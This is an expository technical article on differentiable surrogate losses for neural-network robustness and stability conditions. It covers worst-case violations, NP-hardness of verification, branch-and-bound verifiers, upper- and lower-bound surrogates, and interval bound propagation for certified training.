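# Differentiable surrogate losses for stability and robustness conditions that are too costly to compute exactly

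## Exact stability conditions and why they cannot be used as training losses

A stability or robustness condition requires a system to keep behaving well under every disturbance of a given kind. An image classifier is robust at a photograph if no slight change to the pixels changes the label. A flight controller is stable if the drone returns to level from every tilt within some range. Ideally, developers would measure how badly a model violates such a condition and train it to reduce that number. For most conditions of interest this does not work, because the exact number takes too long to compute at every training step or changes only in jumps, which gives training no gradient to follow. Developers therefore train on a surrogate, a differentiable quantity that is faster to compute and stands in for the exact one, and check the exact condition afterwards if they can.

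Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters (the weights and biases, together written $\theta$) so that a number, the loss $L(\theta)$, falls. The loss usually measures error on example data. Its gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ lists how fast the loss changes with each parameter, and gradient descent takes small repeated steps against it:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta),$$

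where $\eta$ is the step size. Software obtains the gradient by applying the chain rule backwards through the calculation, which costs about as much as a few evaluations of the network. A training run takes thousands to millions of these steps. So a usable loss has to be cheap at every one of them, and its gradient has to carry information at the current parameters, including early on, when the model still fails badly.

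### Three exact conditions

An ordinary loss is an average over examples, but a stability condition must hold for all perturbations, all starting states or all future steps, so a single exception refutes it. We can express the condition as a number by defining a violation, which measures how badly the condition fails at one point, and taking its maximum over the whole set. The condition holds when this worst-case violation is zero or less.

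For a classifier, let $f_\theta(x)$ be the list of scores that the network assigns to the classes, with the highest score giving the label. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, write local robustness at an input $x_0$ with correct label $y_0$ as

$$\arg\max_j f_\theta(x')_j = y_0 \quad \text{for all } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x_0\|_\infty \le \epsilon .$$

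The norm $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest change in any one coordinate, so $\epsilon$ caps every pixel separately. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, one common choice is $\epsilon = 2/255$: each colour value may move by two of its 255 steps. The worst-case violation is the best lead that any wrong class can gain over the right one,

$$v(\theta) = \max_{\|x'-x_0\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\ \max_{i \ne y_0}\ \big[f_\theta(x')_i - f_\theta(x')_{y_0}\big],$$

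and if it is negative, no allowed change to the photograph alters the label.

The condition for fixed points concerns a map $g$ that a system applies over and over, $z_{t+1} = g(z_t)$. A fixed point $z^*$ satisfies $g(z^*) = z^*$. Suppose a room's temperature each hour is 0.8 times the last reading plus 4 degrees. The fixed point is 20 degrees, and a room at 25 goes to 24, then 23.2, and so on down, because the slope 0.8 shrinks every deviation. With many variables the Jacobian $J_g$, the matrix of partial derivatives of the map's outputs with respect to its inputs, takes the place of the slope. Its spectral radius $\rho$, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, takes the place of the slope's size:

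$$\rho\big(J_g(z^*)\big) < 1 .$$

The violation is $\rho - 1 + \delta$, with a small margin $\delta > 0$ because the inequality is strict. This test is exact for all starting points when the map is linear, as Debauche, Edwards and colleagues recall in *Stability Analysis of Switched Linear Systems with Neural Lyapunov Functions*. For a nonlinear map, it covers only deviations small enough for the Jacobian to describe them.

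Larger deviations call for a Lyapunov function, a positive function of the state that falls along every trajectory. Take a neural network that balances a pole. The state $x$ holds the pole's angle and angular velocity, $x^*$ is upright rest, and $g$ gives the next state under the controller. A Lyapunov function $V$ is then something like a bowl with its lowest point at $x^*$, where $V = 0$, and every step has to carry the state lower in the bowl:

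$$V(g(x)) < V(x) \quad \text{for all } x \ne x^* \text{ in a region } \mathcal{B} .$$

The method is attractive because this inequality involves only one step but guarantees behavior over unlimited time. In the worked example from *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial for control engineers by Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), the violation is $V(g(x)) - V(x) + \kappa V(x)$ with $\kappa = 0.1$, so $V$ has to fall by at least a tenth at each step. They test the violation against $10^{-6}$ rather than zero because it is exactly zero at the equilibrium. If trajectories can leave $\mathcal{B}$, a decrease inside $\mathcal{B}$ proves little about their later behavior. Li and colleagues therefore state the condition on a sublevel set, the states with $V(x) \le c$ for some constant $c$. A state that starts in this set can never leave it, provided that the whole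 set lies within the region checked.

### Why training cannot minimise them directly

The robustness condition is hard to compute exactly because the set of possible perturbations is so large. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. Trying only the two extreme values of each would already mean checking $2^{3072}$ images, a number with 925 digits, and the worst perturbation need not be at the extremes. Most of these networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For a fixed pattern of which units are on and off, the network is a linear function and easy to maximise, but $n$ units allow up to $2^n$ patterns. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) applied *Reluplex*, an early exact method, to aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, which allows about $10^{90}$ patterns. Training against the exact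 worst case would require solving this problem for every example at every step, which Kaulen and colleagues call computationally infeasible.

A Lyapunov condition has the same difficulty in fewer dimensions. For a drone with twelve state variables, a grid of 100 values per variable has $10^{24}$ points, and the condition could still fail between them.

Computing the spectral radius, by contrast, requires no search. For a single matrix the calculation is polynomial, meaning that its time grows as a fixed power of the matrix's size, but the matrix is too big. A simulated fluid with 100,000 state variables has a Jacobian of ten billion entries, which takes 40 gigabytes at four bytes each, and finding all the eigenvalues by standard methods takes on the order of $10^{15}$ operations. A research group could do this once, but not at every training step. Janvier, Salomon and Meunier (2026) note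 in *Jacobian Regularization Stabilizes Long-Term Integration of Neural Differential Equations* that software can compute the full Jacobians of neural networks that model physical systems, but that doing so during training takes a great deal of computation and is wasteful when only a norm is needed. Running the simulation for many steps and training on the outcome does produce more stable models, but the gradient then has to pass through every step of the solver, so computation becomes a bottleneck and errors in the gradient accumulate.

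Some quantities would be useless as losses even if they could be computed instantly. Researchers report robustness as certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that a proof shows to be robust. Because this share is based on a count of inputs, a tiny change to one weight almost always leaves it unchanged, so its gradient is zero. Where the count does change, the share jumps and has no gradient. Replacing it with the worst-case violation $v(\theta)$ restores a slope, since $v$ varies smoothly with the weights at most points, but computing $v$ again requires the search over perturbations.

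The spectral radius has a milder form of the same defect. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 1 \\ s & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

has spectral radius $0.9 + \sqrt{s}$ for small positive $s$, and the derivative of $\sqrt{s}$ grows without limit as $s$ approaches zero. Near such points a gradient step can be wildly too long.

### What the hardness results establish

Complexity theory makes "too large to search" precise. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists, a conjecture written P ≠ NP.

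Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies given linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. If the constraints describe a misclassified image within the perturbation set, an input that satisfies them is a counterexample to robustness. Proving robustness is the complementary problem of showing that no such input exists, so the usual phrase "verification is NP-complete" is slightly loose.

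Their proof encodes 3-SAT, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether true-or-false variables can be set so that every clause in a list is true, where each clause joins three variables or their negations by "or". Each variable becomes one network input. For a clause with literals $q_1, q_2, q_3$, a small group of units computes $1 - \max(0,\, 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$, which is 1 if any literal is 1 and 0 if all are 0. The proof then requires the sum of these outputs to equal the number of clauses. Because the inputs are real numbers, the proof also has to keep them near 0 or 1. It does this by computing $\max(0, \varepsilon - x) + \max(0, x - 1 + \varepsilon)$ for a tiny $\varepsilon$ and requiring the result to lie between 0 and $\varepsilon$. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found that this step fails. An input of $x = 0.5$ gives 0, which is allowed, and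 if every input is 0.5, the literals in each clause add up to 1.5, so every formula is counted as satisfiable. Sälzer and Lange repaired the proof, so the theorem stands. They also showed that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, but can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed bound.

A related quantity is the Lipschitz constant, the smallest $L$ for which $\|f(x) - f(y)\| \le L\|x-y\|$ holds for every pair of inputs. A small value guarantees that small perturbations have small effects. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that deciding whether $L$ lies below a given threshold is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) extends the hardness to approximating the Lipschitz constant of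 networks with three or more layers, and to approximating a network's maximum output within any multiplicative factor. This last result matters most for surrogates because it implies that, unless P = NP, any bound on the maximum output that can always be computed in polynomial time must be very loose for some networks.

Stability over time gets harder still when the system can change its rule. In a switched linear system the next state is $A_{\sigma(k)}x_k$, where some outside signal $\sigma$, perhaps an operator changing modes, picks a matrix from a finite set $\Sigma$ at every step. The joint spectral radius is the fastest growth rate that any sequence of choices can produce,

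$$\rho(\Sigma) = \limsup_{k\to\infty}\ \max\big\{\|A\|^{1/k} : A \text{ is a product of } k \text{ matrices from } \Sigma\big\},$$

and the system is stable exactly when $\rho(\Sigma) < 1$. With only two matrices there are already about $10^{15}$ products of length 50. One can bracket $\rho(\Sigma)$ between upper and lower bounds from longer and longer products, as *On the Finiteness Property for Rational Matrices* describes, but no algorithm reaches a guaranteed accuracy in polynomial time unless P = NP.

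No algorithm can always decide whether $\rho(\Sigma) \le 1$, according to *It is undecidable whether the growth rate of a given bilinear system* (2022). The difficulty arises when $\rho(\Sigma) = 1$, because the bracket may then keep shrinking around 1 forever, whereas for any other value it eventually excludes 1. Debauche and colleagues state the undecidability result for $\rho(\Sigma) < 1$, which is the stability question itself. The result for $\rho(\Sigma) \le 1$ is the safer one to state, since *On the Finiteness Property for Rational Matrices* shows that stability is decidable at least for sets in which some finite product attains the maximal growth rate.

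These are all worst-case results. Assuming P ≠ NP, they rule out a fast method that works on every network, but they don't show that any particular network is hard to verify. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of their 300-ReLU networks because many of the units turned out not to matter to the search. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows that the worst-case difficulty survives small random changes to the weights, under a standard assumption close to P ≠ NP. Even after random noise of size $2^{-11}$ is added to every weight, no exact verifier has polynomial expected running time for every starting network. He adds that the theorem does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify. Practical experience is mixed. Kaulen and colleagues report that difficult properties often can't be verified within reasonable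 computing budgets, and there is still enough room for improvement that tool builders held a seventh competition, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

However, even networks that are easy to check exactly take too long to check during training. If an exact check took ten seconds per image, one hundred passes over the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, checked one at a time, would take about nineteen months, not including the training itself.

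### Verifiers and branch and bound

The exact check therefore belongs after training, when a program called a verifier tries to prove or refute the exact condition for one finished model. A complete verifier always reaches an answer if it has enough time, while an incomplete one may not. Li and colleagues describe the usual pipeline in their tool, α,β-CROWN. It begins with an attack, a gradient-guided search for a counterexample, because one counterexample is enough to refute the condition. If the attack finds nothing, the tool computes a quick bound on the violation over the whole set. If that bound is too loose to decide, the tool uses branch and bound. If the time limit expires before the tool reaches an answer, the result is "unknown", which a developer should not count as a pass.

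Branch and bound splits the problem into smaller pieces until a quickly computed bound is enough to decide each one. Suppose the task is to prove that $F(x) = x^2 - x + 0.3$, whose true minimum is 0.05, is positive for all $x$ between 0 and 1. A crude lower bound, which uses the smallest $x^2$ and the largest $x$, gives $0 - 1 + 0.3 = -0.7$, which is too low to prove it. On the piece from 0 to 0.25, the same bound gives 0.05, which proves that $F$ is positive there. Around $x = 0.5$, where the margin is smallest, repeated halving must reach pieces of width 1/32 before the bound is positive. A verifier works the same way with much tighter bounds, and on a graphics processor it can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once. It can split the range of an input, which suits controllers with a handful of state variables, or split a ReLU into its on and off cases, as Katz and colleagues do. The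 number of pieces depends on how tight the bounds are and how small the margin is, and it explodes in bad cases.

A surrogate gives up this exactness in return for speed and a gradient. For example, Scaman and Virmaux use the product of the layers' matrix norms as an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network. The product is quick to compute but can be far too large. In an idealised case that they analyse, with five linear layers, a refined bound is about a hundred times smaller. A developer who penalises the product may therefore be minimising a number that has little to do with the network's real sensitivity.

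That risk is a reason to do the work in a fixed order. The developer first writes down the exact condition, including the set it covers and what counts as a violation, before considering what is easy to compute. The developer then decides whether to tolerate false passes, where the surrogate accepts a model that fails the condition, or false alarms, where it rejects a model that meets it. This decision must come before building the surrogate because it determines the side on which the surrogate must err. After training, the developer checks the final weights against the exact condition, using a verifier if one can handle the model and the strongest available attack otherwise.

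## Choosing which errors the surrogate may make

A surrogate keeps the purpose of the exact condition, which is to detect failures, only if every model that passes the surrogate also meets the exact condition. Let $v(\theta)$ be the worst-case violation and $s(\theta)$ the surrogate, and suppose that a model passes either one when its value is zero or less. The test is whether one set of models lies inside another:

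$$\{\theta : s(\theta) \le 0\} \subseteq \{\theta : v(\theta) \le 0\}.$$

Even a few exceptions, where $s$ can fall without the failure going away, are a risk. Training lowers $s$ by whatever route is easiest, so gradient descent often ends up at one of them.

The test comes from chance-constrained optimisation, in which a planner looks for the best plan that meets uncertain demands with, say, 90% probability. The exact problem is usually intractable, so *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs* (2004) replaces it with a tractable one whose acceptable plans are all acceptable in the original problem too. A later overview, *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019), defines a "safe approximation" as one with this property. A simple way to build one, it explains, is to find a function that is never smaller than the probability of failure and require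 that function to stay below the allowed probability of failure.

An upper-bound surrogate also always meets the containment test, because if $s \ge v$ and $s \le 0$, then $v \le 0$. A lower-bound surrogate does not, because $v$ can still be positive when $s \le 0$. However, if a lower-bound surrogate is positive, then $v$ is positive too, so any failure it reports is real and usually comes with the perturbation that causes it. With a proxy, $s \le 0$ does not guarantee $v \le 0$, and $s > 0$ does not guarantee $v > 0$.

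| Type | False passes possible | False alarms possible | Cost | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | No | Yes | Low for a loose bound, rising steeply as the bound gets tighter | Training models that a verifier should later prove; accepting a finished model |
| Lower bound | Yes | No | One or more model evaluations per perturbation tried | Finding counterexamples; training on them |
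| Proxy | Yes | Yes | Often one extra gradient calculation | Encouraging stability where no affordable bound exists |
| Exact value | No | No | Often exponential in the worst case | Checking a finished model |

Containment depends only on the sign of the surrogate. For example, $s = v/100$ accepts exactly the right models even though it is not an upper bound on $v$. A surrogate that always equals 1 also satisfies containment, because it rejects every model. A useful surrogate must therefore also be tight enough for some good models to pass.

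### A failure in a narrow peak

Suppose that only one number in the input can change, by an amount $d$ between $-1$ and $1$, and that the violation at $d$ is

$$g(d) = -1 + 3\max\!\big(0,\ 1 - |d - 0.7|/0.05\big).$$

The violation is $-1$ except between $d = 0.65$ and $d = 0.75$, where it rises linearly to a true maximum of 2 at $d = 0.7$ and falls linearly back to $-1$. The condition therefore fails clearly, but the violation is positive only where $|d - 0.7| < 1/30$, which is 3.3% of the interval.

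The mean violation is $-0.925$, which looks safe, because the peak has area 0.15 and adds only 0.075 to the average over an interval of length 2. The mean can never exceed the maximum, so it is a lower-bound surrogate, and a very loose one. If we replace the 3 in the formula with a height $a$, the true maximum is $a - 1$ while the mean is $a/40 - 1$. The mean stays negative until $a$ reaches 40, when the true maximum is 39. The mean is also a poor training signal, since lowering the peak by one unit lowers it by only a fortieth of a unit.

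Trying individual points is better, but not reliable. Twenty points drawn uniformly at random all miss the failure with probability $(29/30)^{20} \approx 0.51$, and a 99% chance of hitting it takes 136 points. Twenty evenly spaced points, at $-0.95, -0.85, \dots, 0.95$, miss it because the violation is still exactly $-1$ at 0.65 and 0.75, the two points nearest the peak.

A gradient search that starts at $d = 0$ never moves, because the slope there is zero, and it returns $-1$. With small enough steps, the search finds the peak from any start between 0.65 and 0.75, which is 5% of the interval. Twenty random starts therefore succeed about 64% of the time, compared with 49% for twenty random points without a search. If either method returns a positive value, such as 1.4 at $d = 0.69$, the developer has a genuine counterexample.

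Researchers have mistaken flat gradients for robustness. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) retested published defences for image classifiers with an attack that needs no gradient, because it estimates slopes by comparing the loss at pairs of nearby points. Accuracy under attack fell from 75% to 0% for one defence and from 75% to below 10% for another. They call the gap between the true risk and the risk that a given attack finds "obscurity". *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) likewise notes that any attack that stops short of the worst input gives only a lower bound on the risk, which may create a false sense of security.

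An upper bound requires some knowledge of $g$ between the points. Here the slope never exceeds $3/0.05 = 60$, and no point is more than 1 away from the centre of the interval, so the violation is at most $g(0) + 60 = 59$. This bound is sound but too loose to be useful. For a peak of height $a$, the same calculation gives $20a - 1$. A model with $a = 0.5$ is safe, with a true maximum of $-0.5$, but its bound is 9. Only models with $a \le 0.05$ pass the bound, although every model with $a \le 1$ meets the condition. Training against the bound would therefore flatten the peak to a twentieth of the largest safe height. In a real network, such flattening also removes sensitivity needed to tell inputs apart.

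Splitting the interval makes the bound useful. With $N$ equal cells, every point is within $1/N$ of a cell's midpoint, so a cell whose midpoint lies on the flat part has a bound of $-1 + 60/N$, which is negative once $N$ exceeds 60. With 61 cells, the bound rules out failure in 58 of them. The other three cover the interval from 0.639 to 0.738, which contains the whole failure, and two of their midpoints are counterexamples. The bound over the full interval drops from 59 to 2.30, close to the true value of 2, and the same procedure would now pass any peak with $a$ up to 0.91.

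This takes 61 evaluations instead of one. The extra work is trivial when only one number varies, but the count grows exponentially with the number of variables, as it does for the grid over the drone's twelve state variables. Branch and bound can avoid many of these evaluations by splitting only where the bound is too loose.

A proxy for the same problem might be the size of the slope at the unperturbed input, $|g'(0)|$. This is zero here, so the failing model gets the best possible score. It is 2 for the harmless function $-3 + 2d$, whose maximum is $-1$. A developer who accepted only slopes below 1 would therefore accept the failing model and reject the harmless one. Proxies for stability over time can fail in the same way. For example, a penalty on the column sums of a Jacobian can be zero for an unstable matrix because positive and negative entries cancel.

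### Average and worst-case penalties

The difference between the mean and the maximum also appears in trained networks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compared training methods by two measures. Probabilistic robustness is the chance that a correctly classified image keeps its label under random noise. The other measure is accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks. Their results for ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 include the following, with random noise of up to 0.03 in each colour value on a scale from 0 to 1:

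| Training method | Accuracy on clean images | Probabilistic robustness | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Seconds per pass over the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.85% | 97.64% | 0% | 3 |
| Random uniform noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 0% | 3 |
| Worst share of sampled noise | 89.91% | 98.67% | 0% | 61 |
| PGD attacks | 83.83% | 99.63% | 46.34% | 30 |

Training on random noise made the network very robust to random noise but did not improve its worst-case robustness. Training on attacks improved both, although it lowered clean accuracy by about ten points and took ten times as long. The advantage of training on attacks is larger for stronger random noise. At a noise level of 0.12, the noise-trained network kept its label 70.48% of the time and the attack-trained network 94.85%. Zhang, Wang and colleagues cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for separate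 methods aimed at random noise.

The third method in the table also shows how a lower bound can be misleading. It draws many noise samples and trains on the worst of them. The resulting network still had 33.45% accuracy against 20 steps of PGD, which looks like partial robustness, but it had none against a stronger attack.

An average penalty may be the right choice if the requirement is about averages. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) derives a lower bound on probabilistic robustness, or equivalently an upper bound on the probability of failure. The bound is an instance of Markov's inequality. A misclassified input gives its true label a probability of at most one half, so its cross-entropy loss (minus the logarithm of that probability) is at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. If the average loss under noise is 0.05, the failure probability is at most $0.05/0.693$,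 or about 7.2%. This bound meets the containment test for the requirement "random noise causes an error at most 10% of the time", but not for the requirement "no perturbation causes an error". The narrow peak, with a failure probability of 3.3%, would satisfy the first requirement and violate the second.

The training loss departs further from the worst case because it weights each sampled attack by $\exp(-c \times \text{loss})$ for a constant $c$. With $c = 1$, two attacks with losses of 0.2 and 2.2 get weights of 88% and 12%, so the more damaging attack has much less influence. This weighting is meant to keep training from concentrating on extreme cases and harming overall performance. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) argues more generally that adversarial examples seem to occupy regions of very small volume, so worst-case training overcompensates for rare events. It proposes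 tolerating a chosen share $\rho$ of failing perturbations.

How often perturbations land in a small region depends on what produces them. Sensor noise would rarely land in the narrow peak, but an attacker searches for it. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), coauthor Ian Goodfellow points out that the inputs selected by a one-step gradient attack have zero volume, yet very probably include an error for most undefended models. So an average penalty seems reasonable for random disturbances with a known distribution, but a poor choice against an adversary.

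Many developers use the mean of $\max(0, g)$ as a penalty. Points where the condition holds contribute zero, so they cannot cancel out violations as they can in a plain average of $g$. In the example the penalty equals $1/30$, and for a continuous $g$ it is zero only if there is no violation anywhere. However, training has to estimate the mean from samples, and twenty random samples again give exactly zero about half the time.

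### Averages over data and gaps between samples

Even a perfect bound for each input loses its guarantee if training or reporting averages it over inputs. Suppose 999 inputs have a worst-case violation of $-1$ and one fails with $+2$. The average is $-0.997$, which hides the failure. Uesato and colleagues warn that a model with low expected risk can still do arbitrarily badly on any one input, which matters where a single catastrophic failure is unacceptable. Gilmer and colleagues note that the usual robustness scores are also averages over data. If certified accuracy is 60% on 10,000 test images, each of the other 4,000 images is either misclassified or lacks a proof, and the 6,000 proofs don't cover new images. A developer can at least keep the per-input results and examine the worst ones instead of reporting only the mean.

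Satisfying a condition at sampled points does not prove that it holds between them unless there is a limit on how fast the violation can change. Without that limit, the violation could rise above zero between the samples, however many there are. With a slope limit $L$, a violation of at most $-Lh$ at a sampled point proves that the condition holds within distance $h$ of it. The 61-cell calculation uses a slope limit of 60 to extend the result at each midpoint to the rest of its cell.

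Estimating the slope limit from data is also hard. *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (Dixon, 2026) examines whether functions learned from noisy measurements have a greatest sensitivity to input changes below 1. It shows that a low average prediction error does not settle this, and proposes a test with three outcomes. An estimate of 0.80 with an uncertainty of 0.05 counts as stable, an estimate clearly above 1 as unstable, and 0.98 with the same uncertainty as unresolved. The unresolved zone is unavoidable, since no method can shrink it faster than $n^{-(s-1)/(2s+k)}$, where $n$ is the number of measurements, $k$ the number of inputs and $s$ the smoothness of the function. For $s = 2$ and ten inputs the exponent is $-1/14$, so halving the zone takes at least about 16,000 times as much data. A developer should treat "unresolved" like a verifier's "unknown".

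### Choosing the perturbation set

These bounds apply only to perturbations in the allowed set. If the set omits a real threat, even an exact verifier can't detect the resulting false pass. For example, restricting $d$ to $[-0.5, 0.5]$ excludes the narrow peak, so the model passes with a true maximum of $-1$ over that range. For images, the ball of small changes that researchers test is generally a proper subset of the inputs an attacker could use. As an extreme case, *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) constructs a classifier whose measured risk is 0 and whose true risk is 1.

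Gilmer and colleagues argue that research on small perturbations has mostly adopted the norm ball without a realistic attacker in mind. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or put a bag on it. People barely notice when an image shifts by one pixel, but for most images the shift is a large change in any of the usual norms. They also tested the best defence at the time for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Nobody had broken this defence within the perturbations it was designed for, which were changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. An attack that altered only the background and left the digit readable reduced its accuracy to 0%, and drawing random lines across the image produced an error after a median of six attempts. Their simplest check is the "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unmodified images until the model gets one wrong. A defence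 that lowers accuracy on unmodified images makes this attack easier.

A proof of robustness does not by itself make a system secure. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, point out that a certificate shows only that the predicted label stays constant near an input, not that it is correct. A classifier that gives every input the same label is certified everywhere. Certified accuracy excludes such cases, but computing it requires the true labels, which a deployed system doesn't have. If an attacker has already altered an image, the system may certify the wrong label. An attacker who can see the certificates also learns which regions aren't worth searching.

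The choice of norm can also leave some attacks uncovered. Suppose a certificate covers every change to a CIFAR-10 image of Euclidean length up to 0.5, with colour values from 0 to 1. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values by the same small amount $\epsilon$ makes a change of length $\epsilon\sqrt{3072} \approx 55\,\epsilon$. The certificate therefore covers such changes only up to $\epsilon \approx 0.009$, or about 2.3 steps on the 0–255 scale. Rotating the image usually makes a change longer than 0.5, which the certificate does not cover.

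*Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) argues that certifying norm balls is still worthwhile. It acknowledges the criticism that the norm ball models attackers as too weak, since real attackers need not keep their changes small, and as too strong, since they rarely control every pixel. It replies that nobody can formally define "looks the same to a person", that robustness to small changes is a foundation for robustness to other kinds, and that making models larger does not by itself make them robust. Cullen and colleagues accept that partial protection may be better than none, and worry mainly that the word "guarantee" will lead users to drop other precautions.

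These positions are compatible as long as the developer treats the certificate as covering only one specified set. It is better to start from the disturbances expected in use, such as wind and sensor error for a drone or lighting and rotation for a camera, and then find a formal set that contains them. Enlarging a norm ball works only up to a point. A ball large enough to contain the background changes on MNIST would also contain images of other digits, so no accurate classifier could satisfy the condition.

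### When a false alarm is worth paying for

The right balance between rejecting good models and releasing bad ones depends on how much harm each error does. Suppose that rejecting a good model does harm $A$, perhaps a week of retraining, and that releasing a bad one does harm $B$. If a share $q$ of the models that a surrogate rejects are truly bad, rejecting them all is worthwhile when $qB > (1-q)A$. If one rejected model in twenty is bad, releasing a bad model must do more than 19 times as much harm as rejecting a good one. A flight controller easily meets this condition, but a photo-sorting application is unlikely to, because its mistakes are easy to correct.

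A strict training loss usually lowers accuracy, so whether to use one depends as much on how often the failure will occur as on how bad it is. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which one robust model beats an undefended one only if attackers of the assumed kind are present at least 7.1% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to the *PRBench* results, where PGD training loses 11.02 points on clean images and gains 46.34 under attack. It therefore makes fewer errors overall when attacked images make up more than about 19% of the total. If an error on an attacked image is ten times as harmful as one on a clean image, the threshold falls to about 2.3%.

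It also matters whether a later check can catch the error. If a verifier will examine the finished model, a false pass during training wastes some computation. A false alarm during training is harder to undo, because it steers the model away from good solutions, which then never reach the verifier. *Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most* (Dumouchelle, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compares two approaches to chance-constrained optimisation: safe approximations and a common method that optimises against a limited sample of scenarios. The safe approximations gave objective values several percent worse, and the sampling method often returned plans that failed the constraint. The paper's own method generates many candidates at different levels of caution, then checks each against a much larger set of scenarios. Its average shortfall from the best known result was at most 0.04% on any benchmark.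 A version that guarantees a valid plan with a chosen probability had a shortfall of at most 0.64%, so the guarantee worsened the objective only slightly on these problems.

Neural networks are less convenient because their exact check can run out of time. If the developer needs a proof, a network that survives every attack but that no verifier can prove is of little use, so the false alarms of an upper-bound surrogate are worth accepting during training as well. They are also worth accepting if the surrogate is the last check before release and a failure would be irreversible. If neither an upper bound nor a verifier is available, the surrogate's rate of false passes is unknown, and the most useful next step is to measure it on models small enough to check exactly.

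## Building an upper bound by propagating limits through the network

For local robustness, an upper-bound surrogate can be fast enough to compute at every training step. Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes one in about the time of two ordinary evaluations of the network, and Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) showed how to train large networks with it in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. They also give an example of an attack missing the worst perturbation. On an image of an eight, 200 steps of PGD from ten random starts failed to make a small network misclassify the image, but an exhaustive search found an allowed perturbation that the network classified as a two.

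IBP replaces the single image with a box that sets a lower and an upper limit for each pixel and contains every allowed image. For each layer in turn, IBP computes a new box that contains every output the layer can produce from inputs in the previous box. The last box contains every list of scores that an allowed perturbation can produce, and usually many that none can. The worst scores in the last box are therefore at least as bad as the true worst case.

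### The rules for each layer

An affine layer computes $Wz + b$, and convolutions have this form too. Write the box before the layer as a centre $\mu$ and a radius $r$, so that each value $z_j$ lies between $\mu_j - r_j$ and $\mu_j + r_j$. The box after the layer has

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ is the weight matrix with every entry replaced by its absolute value. If each input $j$ deviates from its centre by $\delta_j$, output $i$ deviates by $\sum_j W_{ij}\delta_j$. This sum is largest when every $\delta_j$ has size $r_j$ and the same sign as $W_{ij}$, which gives $\sum_j |W_{ij}|\,r_j$. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it maps limits to limits: an input between $l$ and $u$ gives an output between $\max(0,l)$ and $\max(0,u)$.

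An example network has two inputs, centred on $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0.5$, with perturbation radius $\epsilon = 0.5$. Its two hidden units are $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. The correct class's score is $h_1 + h_2$ and the wrong class's score is $2h_2 - 0.5$. Without a perturbation, the scores are 2 and 0.5.

The sums inside the two ReLUs have centres 1.5 and 0.5, and both have radius $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$. After the ReLUs, $h_1$ lies between 0.5 and 2.5 and $h_2$ between 0 and 1.5. The correct score is therefore at least 0.5 and the wrong score at most 2.5, so IBP bounds the violation by $2.5 - 0.5 = 2$. The true worst case is $-0.5$, so the network is robust at this input even though the IBP bound is positive.

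Much of the slack comes from bounding the two scores separately. The wrong score reaches 2.5 only if $h_2 = 1.5$, and the correct score falls to 0.5 only if $h_2 = 0$, so both can't happen at once. Gowal and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the scores before they apply the limits. The last layer and the subtraction together form one affine function, here $h_2 - h_1 - 0.5$, whose upper limit is $1.5 - 0.5 - 0.5 = 0.5$. This bound is tighter and takes almost no extra computation, but it is still positive.

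For training, let $m_i$ be the upper limit on the lead of wrong class $i$ over the correct class. The loss is the cross-entropy with these worst-case leads in place of the actual ones:

$$L_{\text{IBP}} = \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{i \ne y_0} e^{m_i}\Big).$$

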